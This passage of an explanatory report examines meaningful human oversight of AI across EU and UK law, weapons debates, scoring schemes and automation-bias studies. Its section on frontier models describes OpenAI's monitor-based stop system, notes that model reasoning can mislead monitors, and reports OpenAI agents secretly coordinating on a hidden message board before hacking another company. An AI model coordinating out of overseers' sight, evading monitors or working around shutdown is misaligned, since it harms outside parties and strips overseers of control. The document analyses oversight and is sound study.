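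None of these clauses sets a minimum time to decide. With 400 applications in a seven-hour day, the recruiter has 63 seconds for each. A lawyer could argue that nobody can oversee the software "effectively" at that speed, and that the measures must match the risks. But even if the provider supplied good explanations, an override and a stop button, the supermarket could still double her workload. *EU AI Act human oversight* points to a separate duty in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to ensure overseers have competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include a reasonable workload, though that interpretation is open to dispute.

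Situation understanding also gets little attention. The clauses concern the system and its output, but the recruiter may also need facts that the system lacks. If the software marks an applicant down because he spent two years out of work, the recruiter needs to find out that he was caring for his father.

The two-person rule in paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a watch list. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match. If one checker wrongly confirms a false match one time in five, two independent checkers would both do so one time in 25. But checkers who see the same blurred picture and the same 97 per cent score are not independent, because whatever misleads one will often mislead the other. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration,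 border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

### Postponed duties and a draft standard

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed most of them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the human oversight rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

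The missing thresholds may come from a technical standard. The European Ombudsman notes that since 1985, EU lawmakers have often put only "essential requirements" into legislation and left the technical detail to European standards. Companies that follow an approved standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume they meet the requirements it covers.

A European committee has drafted such a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes several subjects that Article 14 omits, such as "reaction timeframe", overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These headings appear under risk management, which suggests that providers would set a reaction time for each risk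 instead of taking a single figure from the standard. For the recruiter, a provider might have to consider how much time there is to correct a wrong rejection before the vacancy is filled.

The draft has separate headings for retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It goes beyond awareness of automation bias by including a clause on testing for it, and it also covers the independence of the people who check biometric matches. To test for automation bias, a tester could give some job applications wrong scores and count how many of those scores the recruiter accepts, much as an army could test whether officers can predict a truck's behaviour.

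Such tests are harder than most product checks. Inspectors can use fixed standards to measure accuracy or look for missing documents, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* argues that these traditional methods do not easily cover effective human oversight. Using the same software, a recruiter who catches nine of ten planted errors on a quiet morning may catch far fewer late on a busy Friday.

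### "Meaningful human involvement" in British data law

British lawmakers have used the word "meaningful" for a different purpose, to define which decisions count as automated. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has special rules for "solely automated" significant decisions about people, such as refusing them a benefit or a job. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines "solely automated" as having "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making*.

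Under the Act, an organisation may leave a significant decision to software, but it must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a "right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

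These safeguards therefore apply only when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement. A company has a reason to present a token reviewer's involvement as meaningful, because it would then avoid the duties that come with automated decisions, so the threshold matters more here than it would in a general statement of principle.

The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making) sets out five criteria. The reviewer should:

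- assess the decision at a point where this can actually change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account

The criteria correspond fairly closely to power to affect the system, freedom of choice, system understanding and situation understanding. Their only requirement about time is that the review happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. The guidance sets no minimum length for the review, so a reviewer who gets 63 seconds before the rejection email goes out meets that requirement.

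Organisations should apply the criteria to every decision, because any decision that a spot check misses has no human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. That counts as meaningful involvement, but signing fifty warnings without opening the data should not. The ICO wants organisations to record how people took part, although a ticked box marked "reviewed" would not show whether the manager had looked at the data.

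The ICO's guidance is much less favourable to control in advance than Wood is. Under it, designing or building the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because the designers work long before any decision about a particular person, and neither does entering the data. But a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person may not be making a decision. For example, when software rejects payment cards that a shop has chosen not to accept, the shop made the decision, whereas software that evaluates a tenant's letting history and behaviour before refusing a lease made the decision itself.

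The chair of the UN talks drew a similar line for weapons that strike a specific group of targets chosen by the planners. In both cases, advance control is enough when people have left the machine almost nothing to judge. It is less likely to be enough when a soldier releases a weapon against "any armoured vehicle", because the weapon still has to identify armoured vehicles.

The same section of the Act contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process offers no opportunity for a person to "accept, reject or influence" them, so a decision would not count as entirely automated if an analyst had that opportunity but never used it. The police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The human judgement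 then comes after the decision, when the person affected may already have suffered the consequences.

Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The guidance is still a draft. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations have applied the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

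### What an overseer needs

Neither law contains a full theory of oversight. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and co-authors offered one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and named four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

1. Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
2. Access to knowledge: the overseer can find out what matters about the situation.
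3. Self-control: the overseer can act on their own decision.
4. Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do what the role is for.

The first two cover most of the NATO list, while self-control is newer. By the 350th application, the recruiter may know that she should open the file and have the power to do so, but be too tired to concentrate on it. Even when she is alert, she may have the wrong intentions. For example, if her bonus depends on how many applications she clears, she may prefer not to find errors.

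Sterz and co-authors argue that an effective overseer must be morally responsible and have fitting intentions. This goes further than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. In their example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty of what it does. She would not be an effective overseer by Sterz and co-authors' standard, because she does not want to prevent the harm.

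Article 14 covers the first two conditions reasonably well. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, but no clause addresses the overseer's intentions. A law could hardly require good intentions, but an inspector could examine how the supermarket pays its recruiter and whether it punishes her for slowing down.

Sterz's conditions describe one person, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on them to describe the arrangement around that person. Twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law developed the framework at a seminar in Germany in 2025. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, which excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake and means that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them.

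Their framework separates the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people watch the work and intervene. One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The task layer contains the diagnosis, the software, the doctors who use it, and the hospital's procedures. The oversight layer contains the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, the safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance, their tools, and the time the hospital gives them. A doctor can have a role in both layers, for example by using the software for a diagnosis and correcting its report.

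Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects one patient's report before it causes harm. In systemic oversight, a designer studies many cases and retrains the software. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces laws and contracts. These jobs overlap with Verdiesen and colleagues' periods before, during and after use, but Gaube and colleagues' framework emphasizes more how people pass on warnings. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same error can alert the designer, who may be the only one able to fix the cause.

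In each job, overseers monitor the work, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible. For example, a doctor may have the authority to reject the software's reports but be unable to read all the scans herself instead.

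Several of these conditions depend on time. Information can arrive too late or stay on the screen too briefly, and an intervention can take more effort than the schedule allows. The framework sets no minimum time, but a hospital that filled in its template would have to record how much time it allocates to reviews, which Article 14 does not expressly require.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding level requires a person to take over when the AI fails, and the next requires them to detect its errors. The most demanding level requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone, so the person must also avoid overruling correct outputs. Suppose software gets 20 of 1,000 scans wrong. A doctor catches 15 of the errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 980 correct results, or about 20. Together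 they make about 25 mistakes, five more than the software alone. The review would then be worthwhile only if the errors the doctor caught would have done more harm than the ones the doctor introduced.

The researchers tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The EU's two-person check for biometric matches could have the same problem if each checker relies on the other to catch mistakes.

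### Promises about the most capable models

All these arrangements are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible when, as in some systems, many agents interact, and these systems may also need containment, meaning limits that people build in before deployment.

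Some recent commitments cover how the model itself behaves. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

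These rules support the ability to affect a system's behaviour, and they require the system not to circumvent its controls, which the weapons frameworks mostly take for granted. A munition may misidentify a harvester, but nobody expects it to look for a way around its time limit. A capable agent might get around a stop button, which would make the button useless. The rules would also make behaviour easier to predict if training instilled them, but they would not by themselves give a supervisor more time or a better view of what an agent was doing.

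OpenAI's commitment concerns the stop function. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. Other models monitor the running model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause the job themselves. Control Room receives the identity of any job that has to stop. When that job next requests model output, the computer checks its permission and refuses. Temporarily stored permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

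If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests that depend on it. Roff and Moyes want weapons to fail in a similarly gentle way. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while OpenAI's public products have separate arrangements for shutting models down.

A figure in seconds is more precise than anything in Article 14 or the UN drafts, but it measures only the last part of an intervention, after a person or monitor has noticed the problem and decided to stop the job. Before Control Room, this earlier part had gone badly wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents worked together for months before hacking the AI company Hugging Face, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. A 35-second stop would have made little difference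 while nobody knew about the problem. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and has since expanded its monitoring.

Stopping a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done. If an agent has copied a file to an outside computer, the copy remains after the agent stops. The European rule's power to "reverse" an output and its requirement for a safe state would be useful additions here.

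The British government has made a broader political demand. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
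- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". The first covers understanding and the power to intervene. Its opening words resemble the philosophers' tracking condition, and they also leave open whose wishes count. The next two would give governments and outside experts some of the knowledge that developers now hold. The list omits time to decide and protection for an employee who wants to stop a profitable project. It also sets no thresholds, although the government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

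The first guardrail would be difficult to meet because, according to the institute's leaders, there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes this from their letter to Burnham.

### When agents outpace their readers

Suppose 1,000 agents each produce 50 words a second. In the 35 seconds that a stop may take, they write 1.75 million words, which a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 120 hours to read. More screens or clearer explanations would not make reading it all possible, so for this kind of work every other dimension is limited by the time to decide. The recruiter with 63 seconds per application is rushed but can still look at each one.

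Developers can respond by having other models do the reading, as OpenAI does. People then see only the cases that a monitor flags. Their situation understanding depends on the monitor, and their system understanding has to cover both the agent and the monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A monitor that relies heavily on that reasoning can therefore miss the problem too.

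When a monitor pauses a job automatically, no human makes the decision at that moment, but people exercised control beforehand by choosing what would trigger the pause. Wood could accept this if those people understood the monitor well enough to know what it would stop. The ICO's test for decisions about individuals would not count setting up such a system as meaningful involvement, but a person could still be meaningfully involved if the pause lasts until they review the case.

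The choice of trigger also determines how much work human reviewers have. Suppose agents complete a million jobs a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless jobs, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The company could raise the trigger and employ fewer reviewers, but then more of the dangerous jobs would run without review. None of the three commitments specifies how many alarms one reviewer may handle, or how long a job should stay paused while the reviewer decides.

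## Whether the concept is too vague

A company could quickly add a limit on alarms per reviewer to its commitments. But the UN drafts and Article 14 of the AI Act also leave out such figures. Some critics blame the concept behind all these texts, "meaningful human control", which they consider so vague that almost anyone can claim to have it.

### The critics' case

In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, the debate would shift to what "meaningful" means. At worst, states would use the undefined term in international discussions and base bad policy on it. People might also believe that naming the goal had solved the problems of autonomous weapons.

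Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagined three states that all endorse the principle. State X requires an informed person to approve each action a weapon takes. State Y requires only that a person watch and be able to veto. State Z considers the original programming enough control. All three could sign the same treaty, but if State Z then released an unsupervised weapon, State X would have no agreed definition with which to prove a breach.

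Kwik, in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, makes a similar point about legal argument. Campaigners and the ICRC have said that human control promotes or ensures compliance with the law of armed conflict, but nobody can test that claim until someone specifies what the control consists of. Kwik therefore considers the concept of limited use for making law or policy. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a chapter in a 2024 handbook on military AI, also calls the concept "relatively indeterminate". The charge is serious because a rule can't restrain states if no one can show when a state has broken it.

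Critics often run together four different complaints:

- People disagree about which conditions belong to meaningful human control.
- Nobody has settled how much of each condition is sufficient.
- There is no agreed rule for combining the conditions into one verdict.
- People disagree about which human must have the control.

Fixing one kind of vagueness may not fix the others. For example, requiring at least 30 seconds for a decision would specify how much time is enough, but not whether the officer at the screen or her commander needs that time.

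### Which conditions belong

Boardman and McNeish link the ambiguity of "meaningful human control" to the many rival terms in use. Their table combines four verbs, such as "ensuring" and "preserving", with 45 pairings of adjective and noun to make 180 phrases. The choice of verb hardly matters, and the adjectives mostly express how strong the control must be. The choice of noun matters more. "Supervision" requires somebody to watch and "decision" requires somebody to choose, while "responsibility" might require only that somebody answer for the result. A delegate who replaces one noun with another may therefore be changing what is required.

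The table also contains a negative version, "avoiding" or "preventing" nominal human control. Horowitz and Scharre likewise suggest asking what the phrase excludes. People can agree that a soldier who fires whenever a light comes on lacks control without agreeing on a full list of conditions, but that agreement is little help in judging an officer who has some information and some time.

Even the phrase "meaningful human control" can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" usually describes the control, but it could also restrict who may exercise it. A hospital clerk who can overrule scan-reading software but lacks the training to do so well would not qualify. Or the word could refer to the decisions that matter most in people's lives, in which case a court might let software schedule its hearings but not determine who counts as dangerous.

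Much of the disagreement about the conditions for meaningful human control comes from disagreement about what control is for. Suppose a parole board uses software to predict which prisoners will reoffend. If the board wants accuracy, it should put people where they will correct the most errors. If it wants prisoners to be able to contest decisions, it needs to give them reasons and a hearing, even if hearings rarely change the result. If it mainly wants the public to trust it, a visible official might be enough, even one who never overrules the software. People who disagree about the conditions should first check whether they want control for the same purpose. Boardman and Butcher removed some of this ambiguity by separating control for law and ethics from control for performance.

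Defenders reply that the lists have a common core. Kwik thinks they look incompatible mainly because people propose "loose, independent demands" without relating them to one another or to how armed forces make decisions. Kwik compares lists from Article 36 and the ICRC with an account by Marauhn, who reduces control to knowing and intending the consequences of a decision. At a more general level, Kwik finds four elements in these accounts: awareness, some human involvement in the weapon's life, prediction and accountability.

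But Marauhn's account does not include accountability. Kwik notices this and sets it aside, because the method is to identify what the accounts share. "Some involvement" is also broad enough for both State X and State Z to accept, so they agree partly because the phrase leaves out what they disagree about.

The conditions shared by all four families of framework still rule out some weapons. For example, a commander who releases a weapon without knowing how it selects targets lacks meaningful human control under all four. A claim that a weapon passes must also address the disputed conditions, so the charge of vagueness is much stronger against that claim than against a claim that the weapon fails.

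### How much is enough

Agreement on the conditions would not settle what counts as meeting them. Crootof points out that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's three components, they would probably argue about the meaning of "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful". The NATO requirements have the same problem wherever a project has not yet filled in a blank.

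States' attempts to clarify the concept have been vague too. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the international lawyer Masoud Zamani examines a list that the UN Secretary-General compiled from states' submissions in 2024. According to the list, people must keep sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement to the extent that the law of armed conflict requires. Zamani asks whether the law here means only existing rules or also new ones for autonomous weapons. The list adds no threshold if it means only existing rules, and if it also means new ones, states still have to write them.

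Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". Under this standard, the user of a weapon must be present, conscious and undistracted, and must judge deliberately instead of working through a checklist. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user was paying attention and whether they trusted the AI uncritically. Holland Michel also suggests that a weapon's interface could require the user to check other sources for signs of civilians near the target before approving an attack.

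An engineer could build that check, so it is more precise than most of what states have discussed. But the new adjective is no more precise than the old one, because it does not specify how tired or distracted an officer may be.

A better defence is that the law already relies on open standards. The rule of proportionality prohibits "excessive" civilian harm without setting a number, and commanders must take "feasible" precautions, which the law does not list. Crootof compares human control with the rules that new weapons must not be indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. These rules clearly prohibit some weapons and leave room for honest disagreement about others. For example, campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were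 not inherently unlawful. An open standard can also cover weapons that nobody foresaw, whereas a fixed number of seconds might suit one generation of missiles and not the next.

However, an open standard becomes more precise only if people apply it and others can judge how they did so. Commanders and their legal advisers apply proportionality when they plan strikes, and courts can examine their decisions afterwards.

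Court rulings on when a state is responsible for an armed group abroad have made the word "control" itself much more specific, although they produced two competing tests. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice required "effective control". Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) recount in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that it was not enough for a state to have financed, organised and equipped the group, selected its targets and planned its operation as a whole. In the Tadić case of 1999, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control". The UN's International Law Commission preferred the stricter test in its commentary.

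States have not yet agreed on a binding rule that requires human control over weapons, so courts have no such rule to interpret. Crootof expected states to develop the concept of meaningful human control through practice if they added it to the legal reviews they conduct before adopting new weapons. But these reviews can guide other states only if governments publish them, and Nayak and colleagues report that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

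Criminal trials may not do much to clarify the concept. Crootof, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, expects the intent requirement to protect a commander whose weapon behaves unexpectedly. Judges could then acquit the commander without deciding how much control was enough.

The defence works better for civilian AI. If software rejects a job applicant in Britain, the applicant may dispute whether a person was meaningfully involved, and a regulator or court can decide. Over time, such cases could establish whether opening the file for ten seconds counts as meaningful involvement. But developing the law further does not ensure that it improves. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that the law already affects whether people stay in the loop, often in problematic ways.

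Crootof accepts the imprecision but wants a legal "floor" to limit it, so that no reading of meaningful human control can weaken the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Suppose a commander can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or a crewed bomber. A strict reading might favour the bomber because its crew could call off the attack later, but using it might kill more soldiers and civilians. Crootof would reject any definition that puts control ahead of their safety.

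The floor addresses part of Wood's complaint about "bans in disguise", since it would exclude readings so strict that they prohibit weapons that save lives. It would not exclude readings that are too lax, so State Z could still count programming as control if its weapon met the existing rules. Adopting the floor also means rejecting one view of dignity, because someone who thinks that a machine should never select a person to kill might accept a somewhat higher risk to prevent that.

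### Which human must have control

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the problem with a squad that enters a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides when to fire. All these decisions matter, but the senior commander may have had days to think while the soldier has a fraction of a second. A requirement of "time to decide" could therefore be easy or impossible to meet, depending on whose decision it covers.

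Crootof adds that people might control several aspects of an attack: why somebody is a target, how the attackers use force, whom they harm, and when and where they do so. Different people may control different aspects, as in Ekelhof's account of an air strike. If an autonomous munition replaces the pilot and bomb, people may still control why and how they use force, but no longer exactly when or where. Describing the whole attack as "under human control" hides that change.

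Zamani finds the question harder for software that plans military operations and could replace the staff who now plan them. A general may approve the aims while the software works out many of the steps, and the strike may come long after that approval. "Meaningful human control" does not specify whether an army may use such software at all, or only with safeguards such as an off switch.

Lawmakers could remove most of this vagueness by specifying who must exercise control. A rule could require control by "the person who approves the individual attack", which is close to what Article 36 has wanted since 2013. States that rely on control at an earlier stage would object, so clear wording would not resolve the disagreement.

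### What open wording did for the talks

The people who promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" left it open on purpose. Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that the aim was to encourage conversation and agreement, and Moyes that year called the phrase "a space for discussion and negotiation". Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" was general rather than tied to a context. It also preferred "meaningful" to "effective" or "sufficient" because the word came from a principle rather than a desired outcome. Crootof thinks this openness may be a strength in a legal system that depends on consent. For example, states agreed that everyone has a right to life despite their different positions on abortion and capital punishment.

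Events give this defence some support. Supporters and opponents of a ban were still discussing human control a decade later, and delegates could take part without expertise in machine learning. Nobody can tell whether a precise proposal would have done better, but several states might have rejected one in 2014.

Open wording was supposed to be temporary. Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that the content of the principle "must now be addressed". In September 2026 delegates removed the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. They kept a general phrase about control and human judgement, which helped them reach agreement partly because it committed them to little.

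Holland Michel considers the word "meaningful" a major reason for the lack of progress, along with problems in multilateral diplomacy. But the main objectors also opposed "context-appropriate", so the word probably mattered less than Holland Michel suggests. Another explanation, from Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, is that the United States and some other influential countries fear the concept could invite scrutiny of their armed forces. A government with that fear might object even more strongly to a precise definition, which would make scrutiny easier.

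### Turning control into a score

The remaining complaint is that the frameworks do not explain how to combine their conditions. Nayak and colleagues tried to solve this with a weighted score for autonomous cyber weapons, programs that select their own targets and actions once a state has authorised their use. Each program gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of five conditions.

| Condition | Weight | What earns 0 | What earns 1 |
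|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | No documented study of the program's behaviour before use | A study that covers all the intended conditions of use |
| Prediction | 0.25 | Those who authorise the program cannot see how it selects targets | They can list every possible target in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | No means of aborting | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as it becomes visible | Hours or more pass before it is irreversible |
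| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | People outside the unit can review a full log |

Suppose a program erases the data on a list of enemy military computers. Its operators have studied it thoroughly, know every computer on the list, can abort at any time and keep logs that outsiders can review. But by the time they see that the program has reached a computer, the data on it is gone, so aborting can save only the computers it hasn't reached yet. The program therefore gets 0 for time and 1 for everything else, and its total is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90.

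A weakest-link rule gives a system its lowest individual score, so the same program gets 0.

Whether 0.90 is enough depends on the pass mark, which Nayak and colleagues derive from two legal rules. For proportionality, they require an override score of at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. For distinction, they require every other score to be at least π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian. The pass mark is the weighted total of these minimum scores:

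0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

With the illustrative values of R = 15 and π = 0.85, this comes to 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. The program passes, even though nobody who sees that it has reached a computer can stop it from erasing that computer.

Nayak and colleagues recognise this weakness. In their example, a system that scores 0.60 for override and full marks elsewhere passes with an overall score of 0.88, despite falling far short of the minimum for override. They therefore also compare each score with its own minimum. The data-erasing program fails this check because its score of 0 for time is below the minimum of 0.85.

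Using a weighted total assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness at a fixed rate. With these weights, going from no time to several hours adds only a third as much to the total as going from the bottom to the top of the override scale. Nayak and colleagues write that no condition "can be traded away for a higher total", but this holds only while the other scores stay the same. If designers cut the time score from 0.5 to 0 and raised the override score from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would rise by 0.01.

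The weakest-link rule assumes that nothing can make up for a missing condition. This is plausible for understanding, since operators who have no idea what a program does cannot use their other powers sensibly. It is less plausible for audit, because if a fire destroyed the only log after a mission, the score would fall to 0 even though the fire did not change how much control the operators had during the mission. The rule also treats 0.4 for time as being as bad as 0.4 for audit, and only an improvement to the lowest score can raise the result. It ranks a program with 0.6 on every condition above one with 0.55 for time and 0.95 for the rest, but the weighted totals are 0.60 and 0.91, and most buyers would reasonably choose the second program.

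Weights also reflect that some conditions can compensate for others. The operators of the data-erasing program chose every computer on the list beforehand. If they checked the list carefully and nothing has changed since, the lack of time may do little harm, and a score of 0 is too low. Weights also make the value judgement visible, because someone who thinks time deserves more than 0.10 can change the number and see which verdicts change.

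A third method is to raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. A program with 0.1 for time and full marks elsewhere would get about 0.79, compared with 0.91 from the weighted total and 0.1 from the weakest-link rule. A program with 0 for time would still get 0. For most purposes, it would be more sensible to set a separate minimum for each condition and use weights only to compare systems that meet every minimum. The minimum for time could be lower when people have recently checked a complete list of targets.

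Instead of using a score, states could adopt Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule. Officials would check whether a weapon is on the list of agreed exceptions. *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) contrasts this rule with general criteria for all weapons.

The numbers are hard to defend. Nayak and colleagues found no published study that asked people to weigh these five conditions, and they call their weights illustrative. They acknowledge that no court has adopted R = 15, and armies have no common unit for military advantage and civilian deaths. For wholly civilian targets, their pass mark rises to 0.98, which a program with perfect scores would still clear. But a deliberate attack on a working civilian hospital is unlawful however well people control the weapon. A high score is therefore at most evidence of control, and a lawyer would still have to check the target.

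Nayak and colleagues scored eleven past cyber operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states. The scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, all well below the pass mark. An imagined defensive system with strong safeguards passed with 0.91. The researchers then had three separate instances of a language model score the same cases from the written criteria. The instances also placed all eleven operations far below the pass mark, but they gave the imagined system only 0.80 to 0.82, so it failed. Their scores agreed closely, though copies of one model probably agree more than three human experts would. The criteria were precise enough to identify the clear failures, though these were easy to recognize without a formula, but the verdict on the one borderline case depended on who did the scoring.

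## Whether people who meet the conditions control the system in practice

A high score on conditions like these shows that operators can intervene, but they may not do so in practice. An operator with a working abort button, a clear display and a training certificate may still approve everything the system proposes.

The expert group at the UN has discussed this danger as "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish explain the term as an illusion of control, in which an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy. These people have too little time, understanding or ability to affect the system in an informed way. An inspector can often spot a missing button or a two-second deadline much more easily than an operator who seems to meet every condition but still makes no difference.

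### The moral crumple zone

Nominal control also affects who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the technology at their expense, whether or not anyone planned it.

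One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The automatic shutdown worked, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Workers had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had to infer the cooling water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

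Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where it began, and had kept the reactor running. The operators had the power to intervene and used it, but their intervention did harm because they lacked system understanding. The control room would still have passed a check for a working override.

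Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The driver faced possible manslaughter charges, while the other people who shaped the car's behaviour got less attention.

This is a problem for frameworks that require an identifiable person to answer for every attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's "accountability attractor" has to be someone who can fairly face charges. If an army names such a person but gives them no real chance to refuse a bad strike, it has created a moral crumple zone. The organisation chart would not show whether the person had that chance.

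### What people do when the machine is wrong

Researchers can look for nominal control by giving people bad advice on purpose and counting how often they follow it.

The doctors in one such trial met many of the frameworks' conditions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. In mid-2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, ignore them or use conventional references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

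The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 percentage points on average. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

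The trial tests freedom of choice and understanding of the system together. A general course, twelve minutes per case and complete freedom to refuse were not enough to protect the doctors from bad advice. But every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether those who received faulty advice did worse than they would have without AI.

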